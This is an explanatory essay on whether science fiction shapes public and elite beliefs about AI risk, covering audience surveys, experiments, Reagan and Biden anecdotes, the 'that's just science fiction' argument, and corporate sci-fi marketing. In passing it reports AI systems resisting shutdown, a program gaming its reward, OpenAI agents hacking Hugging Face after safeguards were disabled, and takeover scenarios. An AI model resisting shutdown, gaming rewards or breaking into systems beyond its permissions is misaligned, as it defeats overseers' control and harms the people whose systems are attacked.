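Psychologists and media scholars have proposed several ways fiction could change what people believe. One is ease of recall. If people find a robot revolt likely because they can easily picture one, merely reminding them of Skynet should make them more worried. Another is absorption. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that people who lose themselves in a story dispute it less and come away with beliefs closer to it, so a gripping film should have more effect than a dull one. A third is long exposure. The communication scholar George Gerbner thought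 that heavy television viewers slowly come to see the world as television shows it, so people who watch a lot of science fiction should have different beliefs about AI from people who watch little.

### Comparing fans with other people

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018). They asked which popular films and series respondents had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons.

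The survey also contained two experiments. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't change people's answers, as Carpenter had found in an earlier survey. Asking half the sample about films before weapons made no difference overall, but it increased opposition among the most devoted fans. In their summary for Good Authority, a politics site, Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong, but they don't give its size.

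The gap between fans and other people is only a correlation, because people choose what they watch. Someone who already distrusts military robots may enjoy films that portray them as dangerous. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of a cause, because a random half of the sample got the film questions first. But it rests on a small group of devoted fans. If they made up a tenth of the sample, each half would contain about 50 of them, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 or 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

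Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official quoted by ICDS (2018), wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Young and Carpenter's results suggest that most still would. When they asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. People can also oppose these weapons without expecting AI to rebel, since a weapon that obeys its orders can still kill the wrong people.

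Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, had a stronger design because they surveyed the same people twice, questioning 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. How much science fiction people watched in March didn't predict how their support changed. The estimated difference between the lightest and heaviest viewers was 0.06 points in AI's favour, with a margin of error of about 0.2, which makes a large overall effect in either direction unlikely.

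Science fiction did seem to matter when combined with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that Brewer and colleagues' model predicts for the autumn.

| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

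Fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, perhaps because coverage in 2020 was mostly positive and made friendly robots seem more believable than hostile ones. Fans who often talked about technology became less favourable, perhaps because people would rather talk about a murderous computer than a helpful one. These explanations are guesses. All such combinations together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes.

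The same survey included a rough test of ease of recall. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% of people mentioned science fiction, and 35 of the 1,936 named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Those who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else did. People who think of a film first evidently don't necessarily believe it, although support for AI is an imperfect measure of how dangerous people think it is.

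Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. Of those who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 24% believed in a possible takeover, against 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. With groups of this size, that gap could easily be chance, although the study reports it as statistically significant, probably because its test included the many people with no opinion on realism. The gap in optimism was clearer. Among people who took a side, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI, compared with 64% of those who didn't. This may be because people who believe what films show also believe in the helpful robots.

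### British reactions to eight stories about AI

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about the four hopes and four fears about AI that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and nonfiction. They condensed each into a sentence and asked people whether they had heard the idea, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
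|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
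| Turn people into something more like machines | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

The four ideas that most people had heard of are also the four that most people thought likely. Ease of recall would explain this, but people may also hear more about things that really are more likely. The survey had no question about where people had heard each idea. Of the 622 people who answered a question asking them to describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction.

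People can pick up a film's ideas without having seen it, which makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of Americans had seen none of several films about AI. Even those people know roughly what the Terminator is. Suppose films have raised everybody's estimate of the chance of conflict from 10% to 20%, and being a fan adds one more percentage point. A survey comparing fans with other people would find only the one-point difference, because both groups' estimates would include the ten-point rise.

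Interviews can detect some of this shared influence. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. The students described terrible futures in detail but could say little about good ones beyond easier housework and better healthcare. Most thought the terrible futures were exaggerated and, if possible at all, 100 to 200 years away. Films had shaped what they imagined without convincing them that it would happen. A few thought better of AI because they found the films unfairly negative.

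### What experiments have tested

Fans choose which films they watch, but an experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed people pictures of either menacing fictional AIs, such as Skynet, or harmless helper robots, along with a text about AI's benefits or its dangers. According to Brewer and colleagues, support for AI was lowest with the menacing pictures and the text about dangers, and highest with the harmless robots and the text about benefits. The pictures had no plot, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of being absorbed in a story.

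No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people read or watch a story about AI and then estimate how dangerous AI is. The closest experiments used other material. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) gave people facts about an invented AI called Corion, including whether it had feelings, and a short description of its working day, then measured how harmful they thought Corion was. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a "Doomsday" group that read articles about large-scale risks.

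In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to imagine how distant policy risks might affect them personally. This made the risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. Feeling closer to a risk was linked to a bigger difference in attitudes towards satellites, which few people have firm views about, than towards science funding. If fiction about AI works similarly, it may have had more influence when hardly anyone had an opinion about AI than it does now.

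### Do viewers remember the threat or the victory?

In most films about a dangerous AI, the machine attacks and people beat it. Viewers could learn to expect both, but the audience studies measure fear, support or concern, which can't show whether viewers learned to expect people to win. Someone who expects a war with machines and is sure that people will win may well tick "concerned", and so may someone who expects everyone to die.

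A few studies come close to measuring confidence that humans can control AI. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 62% of people disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. But people who think companies won't listen to them may still trust the army to defeat a hostile AI. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* measures students' sense of control separately from their sense of threat, but the threat is to their careers and status.

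The best related experiments are about dystopian fiction in general. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris report three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't make people feel less able to affect politics. Audiences apparently concluded that one should fight a cruel regime. The experiments don't show whether they also became more confident of winning against a machine.

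Some answers in other studies hint that audiences notice more than the threat. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 16% of people called the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI positive and another 40% called it mixed, possibly because one of the machines protects the heroes from the second film onwards. One of the Budapest students, asked for a very negative future, described "the worst I can imagine" as a civil war between people and robots, after which the survivors live in smaller communities under a robot dictatorship.

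No published study seems to have measured confidence in human victory separately from fear after people watched AI fiction. An experiment could do this by changing only the ending. Researchers would make a short film in which an AI turns on people, with the same cast, attack and length in every version, and assign viewers at random to one of four groups:

1. People defeat the AI.
2. The AI defeats people.
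3. The film stops before either side wins.
4. The film is about something else entirely.

Afterwards, viewers would separately estimate the chance that real AI will act against people and the chance that people would lose if it did. They would also rate their worry and say whether governments should act now or wait for clearer signs of trouble. The researchers would ask about an unrelated danger, such as an asteroid strike, to check whether a sad ending makes people gloomier about everything. Because a short-lived effect would matter little, they would repeat the questions a month later.

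Researchers need to ask separately how likely a conflict with AI is and how likely humanity would be to lose it, because a film can raise one estimate and lower the other. Suppose viewers of the unrelated film give a 20% chance of conflict and a 50% chance of losing it, which makes the overall chance of losing to AI 10%. Viewers of the film in which people win might answer 30% and 30%, which makes it 9%. They would be more afraid of an attack but slightly less convinced that AI will defeat humanity. Researchers who asked only about worry would detect only the increased fear.

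The experiment would need a fairly large sample, because people's guesses about AI vary so much. If answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of σ, the number of viewers per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)².

With a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and a difference of 5 points, *n* is about 565 people per group, or 2,260 for all four groups, far fewer than the 10,800 people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines.

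If viewers thought human defeat was less likely after watching humans win than after watching them lose, they would be learning from endings. If the ending made no difference but every AI version raised their estimates of the chance of conflict, they would be learning only about the threat. No difference at all would be harder to interpret. Viewers have seen heroes win all their lives, so one more victory may not change their estimates. They may also discount the victory as a convention, as one Budapest student did with conflict when he said that films need a struggle because their purpose is to be watched.

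### What current polls can show

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), 38% of the 1,202 people polled were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned and 25% were not concerned. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

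Such figures depend heavily on the question. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Taken literally, this includes AI, so it should worry at least as many people as AI alone. But "will cause" is stronger than "potential threat", and people asked about technology in general may not think of AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who think extinction is likely may expect it to be far off, like the Budapest students, or think that nothing they do will prevent it.

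None of these polls can show that films caused the worry, and changes over time suggest that other causes now matter more. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45% and 44%. Both groups grew up with the same *Terminator* films, which were already decades old in 2023. Newer films could have contributed, and *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026) describes a recent run of films about tech villains. But a split between liberals and conservatives looks more like the effect of politics and news.

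There has been plenty of news about AI's dangers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that a mid-September poll followed warnings from industry figures, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

People also draw on their own experience of AI. Vicsek and Pinter did half their interviews before ChatGPT appeared and half afterwards, and the later students relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some found from using AI that the films exaggerated, while others thought the films might be partly right, given how fluently a chatbot could already talk. Familiarity hasn't reassured Americans overall. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports on a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than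 good in their daily lives. That was up from 44% a year earlier, though many more people were using AI.

Films may still affect how people interpret the news. A report that an AI broke out of its sandbox may be more alarming to someone who knows a story in which an AI escapes. So the polls can't rule out that fiction is part of the reason concern was already above 40% in 2023, even if fiction can't explain the rise since then.

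Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) suggest that Chinese people are more favourable to AI partly because they grew up without the West's dark science fiction. They also point out that Chinese people trust their government more and read more positive news about AI, and either could produce the same difference.

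### Films that moved presidents

A film could matter a great deal without changing public opinion if it changed one powerful person's mind. At Camp David on 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan recounted the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

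Reagan's question after watching WarGames is good evidence that a film can put an issue on a president's agenda. It is weaker evidence that the film changed policy, since officials already knew about the problem and might have acted anyway. The question was also about computer break-ins, not about a computer that starts a war by itself. Reagan asked an expert to check instead of treating the film as proof. The film itself drew on expert advice, since its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s.

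A film can upset a president without determining his response, as Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* suggests. In October 1983 he saw the television film, which is about a nuclear attack on Kansas in which nobody wins, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Many campaigners hoped the film would turn viewers against nuclear weapons altogether, but Reagan concluded that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war.

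Reagan sometimes trusted fiction more directly. In 1986 he recommended Tom Clancy's novel *Red Storm Rising* to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions. *Tom Clancy novels shaped American foreign policy* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018) describes a theory of how this happens, from the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave. They argue that stories give audiences "synthetic experiences", which mix with what they know and can crowd it out.

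These anecdotes are also a skewed sample, because nobody records which films left a president's views unchanged. Reagan watched several hundred films as president, and historians write about the few he acted on or mentioned in his diary.

Joe Biden's viewing of *Dead Reckoning Part One* is the case closest to AI risk, but the timing makes its influence hard to judge. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. The White House had already announced in July, the month the film came out, that it was working on an order. The film also ends before anyone defeats the Entity, its AI villain, and the sequel in which people win came out four months after Biden left office.

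## "That's just science fiction" as an argument

For at least a decade, some people have treated a warning's resemblance to a film as a reason to ignore it. In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski told a conference in Zagreb that a computer taking over the world was a stock science-fiction plot, though he gave many other reasons for doubting the danger.

### Who uses the phrase

The most prominent person making this argument today is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for advanced AI. On a podcast in January 2026, Huang complained that respected people had done "a lot of damage" by spreading a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world, which he called "not helpful" to people, industry, society or governments. According to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), one of his reasons is that constant pessimism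 scares people away from investing in making AI safer. TechSpot reports that he also said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

Huang had hardened his position by July. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) quotes him calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and telling policymakers that the futures they were hearing about were "science fiction". He didn't want them to restrict AI over scenarios that haven't materialised.

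Among scientists, Yann LeCun has used the phrase for years. CoinGeek reports that LeCun, then at Meta, told the Financial Times that the threat was a product of science fiction and watching *The Terminator* too often. He was still calling AI takeover science fiction in Seoul in October 2026.

Reviewers have used the phrase against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The summary above journalist James Ball's review (*The end is nigh*, 2025) calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and bad analysis. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised it as "entertaining science fiction" but found its account of how AI would kill everyone unconvincing. A Spectator article about people who think doom is likely more generally criticizes "reams of science-fictional argumentation by Yudkowsky and others".

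Donald Trump prefers the word "hoax". In September 2026 he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang was milder that day, rejecting predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science" but praising the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and was warning that AI could kill everyone.

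Calling a warning a hoax, unlike calling it science fiction, implies that the people who give it are insincere. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump's adviser David Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) also rejects the warnings, but thinks that Coxon and others who give them are sincere.

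### What it can mean

Someone who calls a warning science fiction could mean any of four things:

1. The idea came from fiction.
2. The idea resembles fiction.
3. The danger requires technology that exists only in fiction.
4. People believe in the danger because fiction has misled them.

Huang's remarks in January don't fit any of these very well, since he was mainly talking about the effects of the warnings. LeCun has made a similar complaint. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him as saying that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. That would be a good reason to speak carefully around teenagers, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

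**The idea came from fiction.** In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs". The next year Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made real ones possible. Wells had also imagined a material that blocks gravity, in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), and nobody has made one. Both ideas appeared in Wells's novels, so only physics could show which would work.

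A claim's origin in fiction does matter to someone who believes the claim only because of a story. If writers would have told the story whether or not the claim was true, the story isn't evidence for or against it. The believer should then return to the probability they would have given the claim without the story, not to a lower one.

**The idea resembles fiction.** This can be evidence against a warning, but only weak evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a warning is correct, and *R* the observation that it resembles science fiction. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

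odds of *H* given *R* = odds of *H* × *P*(*R* | *H*) / *P*(*R* | not *H*).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 40% of false warnings about technology resemble science fiction, but only 20% of correct ones do. The ratio is then one half. The odds that a warning is correct, if they were 1 to 9 (a 10% chance), fall to 1 to 18 (about a 5% chance).

These percentages are invented, but they show how strong the evidence would have to be to justify "complete nonsense". Lowering the probability that the same warning is correct from 10% to 0.1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1/111. If 40% of false warnings resemble science fiction, then fewer than one in 250 correct warnings could resemble it. That is hard to believe, because novelists described both atomic weapons and mass electronic surveillance before they existed.

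Judging a warning by its resemblance to fiction is only a substitute for examining it. Someone who has read an engineer's report on a cracked bridge learns nothing more from the fact that bridges collapse in films. For someone who has no time to examine the evidence, a warning that includes details writers add for drama, such as a machine that hates people, deserves more suspicion than one that only shares a subject with a film.

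**The danger requires fictional technology.** This is a better objection, because a plan that depends on something impossible will fail. Some scenarios of AI takeover rely on tiny self-copying machines, or on an AI that can make anyone do anything just by talking to them, but others don't. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, uses money, human helpers and an engineered virus. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. AI-designed viruses are therefore no longer only fictional, though designing one that spreads among people would be much harder.

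Superintelligence itself is harder to remove from these scenarios. As the article in The Spectator points out, nobody knows how to build one or how it would behave. The first point is a reason to doubt that the danger is close, but if nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave, nobody can know that it would be harmless. Marcus rejects the warnings of extinction but presumes that machines will eventually become superintelligent.

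**Fiction has misled the believers.** There is little evidence for this psychological claim. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, people who thought of science fiction first when asked about AI supported the technology about as much as everyone else. Researchers who warn of extinction may be different, since many of them grew up on science fiction. People who give warnings also borrow from it. According to an article from the IET, a British engineering institution, the threat would be much harder to explain without fiction's doomsday stories. But a person can use a film to explain a belief they hold for other reasons.

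### The strongest version

The phrase can also be shorthand for a more careful argument, which combines the missing technology with the misled believers:

1. There is no clear sign that AI is about to cause a catastrophe, and no known path to one that uses only things people understand well.
2. So far, such catastrophes have happened only in fiction.
3. A person who finds one likely and close has therefore probably taken fiction as a guide to the future.
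4. Fiction is a bad guide to the future, so that person should be less confident.

Listing science-fiction ideas that came true does little to weaken this argument, which assumes only that an idea found solely in fiction needs evidence from outside fiction, not that everything in fiction is false. Yudkowsky could hardly reject that principle, since he objects when other people use fiction as evidence.

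Marcus comes closest to making this argument in public. He says that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He adds that people who warn of extinction seem to know nothing about how wars work. Philip Ball has a similar complaint about Coxon, who pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when CNN asked him how AI could drive humanity extinct. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had.

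The argument depends almost entirely on its first step. If there is no known path, that is already a serious objection, and mentioning fiction only adds a guess about why people overlooked it. But if there is a path, people could have learned of the danger by studying that path, so the third step fails.

### Evidence that doesn't come from stories

To answer the strongest version of this objection, people who warn about AI need arguments and observations that don't depend on fiction, and some of these now exist.

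One is a mathematical argument about shutdown. Suppose a machine can either let people turn it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose also that its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four outcomes highest. For three goals out of four, the machine can get what it most wants only by staying on. With *n* outcomes available to a machine that stays on, the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is

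*n* / (*n* + 1),

which is 99% when *n* is 99. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The argument needs no hatred, pride or plot. It also doesn't give a probability for real AI, because developers don't choose goals at random and a trained system may not pursue any goal consistently.

Some of the evidence also comes from observing real AI systems. A program that was not trained on text drove its boat in circles to collect points, language models have interfered with attempts to switch them off, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computer systems. Some language models may have learned such behaviour from stories, but it is still real evidence because people observed it.

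Sceptics can still dispute what the observations mean. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that they could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a fair correction to reports that the AI had "gone rogue". But the engineers weren't paying attention, and a danger that depends on carelessness is much easier to believe in than one that depends on a machine becoming conscious and angry.

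Some warnings are now specific enough to test. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, unless companies spent more time on safeguards. By September 2027 people will know whether anything like this has happened. If it hasn't, that won't prove Amodei wrong, because the companies might have improved their safeguards.

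The first step of the strongest version is therefore out of date as an objection to the claim that AI could act against people, because incident reports now provide evidence about the chance of conflict from outside fiction. The objection is much stronger against the claim that such a conflict would kill everyone. Nobody has observed anything close to that, and there is very little evidence from outside fiction about the chance of human defeat. The case for it still consists of general arguments about greater intelligence and illustrations such as Sable.

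### What scholarly critics add

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes the connection with fiction in much more detail, tracing speculation about advanced AI to science fiction, religious longing and the ideology of the technology industry. Grba argues that fiction has inspired generations of engineers but has also made certain ideas seem established whether or not they are sound. One such idea is the singularity, a supposed point at which technological progress speeds up irreversibly and people merge with machines. Its critics call it "the rapture of the geeks".

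Grba traces the idea of runaway AI from the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, through I. J. Good to Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge in the 1980s. Of these five, only Vinge was a novelist, and he was also a computer scientist, so this history doesn't show that the idea began in fiction.

The paper's better objections don't depend on where ideas came from. Grba points out that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, so claims about machines with vastly more of it are hard to make precise. People who plan to align AI with "human values" often assume that everyone shares the same values, when people disagree and some have far more power than others. Grba also cites critics who think researchers of existential risk focus on AI at the expense of disasters for which there is plenty of data.

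Grba is less convincing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Grba objects that software built to pursue one goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues only that the machine would seek power as a means to its goal. Grba also says that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise. The book has a chapter on possible routes to it, which Grba's paper doesn't mention, though the chapter doesn't give a detailed plan for building one.

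In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature more systematically. They searched two large databases for papers on AI and existential risk, found 233, and read the 81 that remained after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, including calculations of when AI would pass a catastrophic tipping point. Some papers made consciousness part of the definition of dangerous AI, and one predicted that machines would develop motives once they became aware of their own mortality. Few discussed who owns the machines or what infrastructure they need.

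A machine that becomes aware of its own death and starts to want things is close to the plot of many films, so this is good evidence that some scholars have absorbed fiction's assumptions. It is weaker evidence about the best arguments for worrying about AI, because Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers from the two databases, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search also dates from September 2024, before the blackmail and shutdown tests and the attack on Hugging Face.

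They argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of a whole scenario such as Sable's, but people can test parts of one, for example by checking whether a model will resist shutdown or hide what it is doing.

### Does explaining a belief refute it?

Defenders of the warnings often reply that critics explain why people believe in the danger without showing that it isn't real. C. S. Lewis named this mistake "Bulverism" in the 1940s, after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." She may be right about his motives, but his claim about the triangle is still true.

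The beliefs of people who dismiss the warnings can be explained in the same way. Huang's company earns a fortune from the growth of AI, which could explain why he calls the warnings science fiction. Basu suggests that Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to take it from him. Explaining why someone holds a belief can't be enough to refute it, because then the belief that AI is dangerous and the belief that it isn't would both be false.

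But the reply works less well when the evidence is someone's belief rather than an argument, which other people can check without knowing anything about its author. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at that number. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that only a "moron" would ignore experts who say such things. Anyone who follows that advice is relying on the experts' judgement, so it matters where their judgement comes from. If they would be just as worried in a world where AI was safe, whether because of novels or because of the people they spend time with, their worry is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

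Ball's second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has exploited both the long history of stories about intelligent machines and the public's habit of deferring to the people who build them. That justifies asking Hubinger to explain his reasoning, but not assuming that he has none.

### Present harms were science fiction too

Some critics want people to worry about harms that AI is already doing. Lennard, for instance, thinks talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons. When such critics add that the future harms are only science fiction, defenders of the warnings have an answer, which is that the present harms were science fiction first. They cite three examples from the 1950s:

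- In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man acquires a machine that draws, enters one of its pictures in a competition and wins. In 2022 a picture made with the image generator Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.
- In Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), a computer called Multivac predicts crimes, and officials put a man under house arrest over a murder he knows nothing about. Police forces have since used software to predict where crimes will happen and who will commit them.
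- In the comic "Judgment Day" (1953), by Al Feldstein and Joe Orlando, robots discriminate against other robots because of the colour of their casing. Real software has discriminated against people by race and sex.

On this view, critics who accept these harms but reject others for sounding like science fiction are making an "isolated demand for rigor". Scott Alexander introduced the term in 2014 to describe applying a strict standard only to claims one already dislikes.

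The examples do refute the rule that anything from science fiction must be false, since one counterexample is enough. But some match reality better than others. "Judgment Day" is about racial segregation in America, with robots standing in for people, and wasn't written with biased software in mind. Machine art is an odd choice of accepted harm, since some people think it benefits artists. Asimov's story is the closest match, but only half of it has roughly come true. In the other half, Multivac turns out to be manipulating people into destroying it, because it is tired of carrying the world's troubles and wants to die. This suggests that an idea's appearance in fiction is little evidence for or against it.

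Defenders also chose these examples because they came true. A list of three successes can't show how often science fiction is right, and it leaves out the many stories about teleportation and faster-than-light travel. If writers have had a thousand distinct ideas about future technology, three listed successes are compatible with a success rate of 1% or 50%.

Some critics apply the same standard to predictive policing and human extinction, asking for an observed case before they accept any harm. People accept that predictive policing is real because police forces have bought and used the software. But anyone applying this standard would have rejected Asimov's warning for about fifty years, and after human extinction nobody would be left to accept the evidence.

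The charge applies better to a critic who demands an observed example of every danger but accepts forecasts of AI's benefits without one. Many of those benefits are just as familiar from science fiction.

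## Optimistic science fiction in technology companies' visions and marketing

Technology companies often praise their products by comparing them to science fiction. When Amazon interviewed Rohit Prasad for its website about becoming head of the voice assistant Alexa, the interviewer said that for many people the talking computer was "still science fiction" and asked how he was making it real. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by contrast, uses the term "science fiction" to tell policymakers that a possible future isn't worth their attention.

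### The Star Trek computer

Prasad answered that *Star Trek* had inspired him. In the original 1960s series, the crew could talk to the ship's computer from any room to ask for information or control the ship. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, pretended to be that computer in childhood games, and Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo* quotes him saying that Alexa should become like it in the long term. Google codenamed its own assistant Majel, and Fortune (2019) notes that the actress Majel Barrett voiced the computer.

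Amazon's engineers made sensible use of Star Trek when they took its idea of how people might use a computer and tried to build it. David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, told Fortune (2016) that Alexa should do "exactly what the Star Trek computer did", but that this would take "years and years". He was describing a goal, which needs much less evidence than a forecast.

However, the series is a poor guide to the consequences of such a computer, because nobody aboard the ship pays for it or wonders who keeps a record of what they say. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long. A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

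*Star Trek* also has a less reassuring computer, which no company has named a product after. In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), the crew hand the ship over to a new machine called M-5 for a military exercise. It fires on other ships, kills hundreds of people and resists all attempts to switch it off.

### Her

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose a more awkward model, the film *Her*, which he had praised for foreseeing that people would use AI by talking to it. On 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could chat aloud and laugh at jokes, he posted a single word, "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the AI in the film, then revealed that she had turned down his request to voice ChatGPT, and complained that one of its voices sounded eerily like her own. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress, but it withdrew the voice.

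Altman was right about the conversation, but the rest of the film is much sadder. Theodore, lonely after the end of his marriage, falls in love with an AI called Samantha. He later finds out that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Then she and all the other AIs leave, and nobody can stop them. NZ Herald points out that his relationship with her also cuts him off from other people.

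The company that sells Samantha barely appears in the film, so the story leaves out what happens when a business profits from keeping lonely people talking. Researchers have since found companion apps that use guilt to stop users from saying goodbye.

### Elon Musk's favourite books

Elon Musk's company SpaceX lands rockets on two drone ships called *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. Both names come from spacecraft in *The Player of Games* (1988), one of Iain Banks's novels about an interstellar society called the Culture. In 2018 Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described best.

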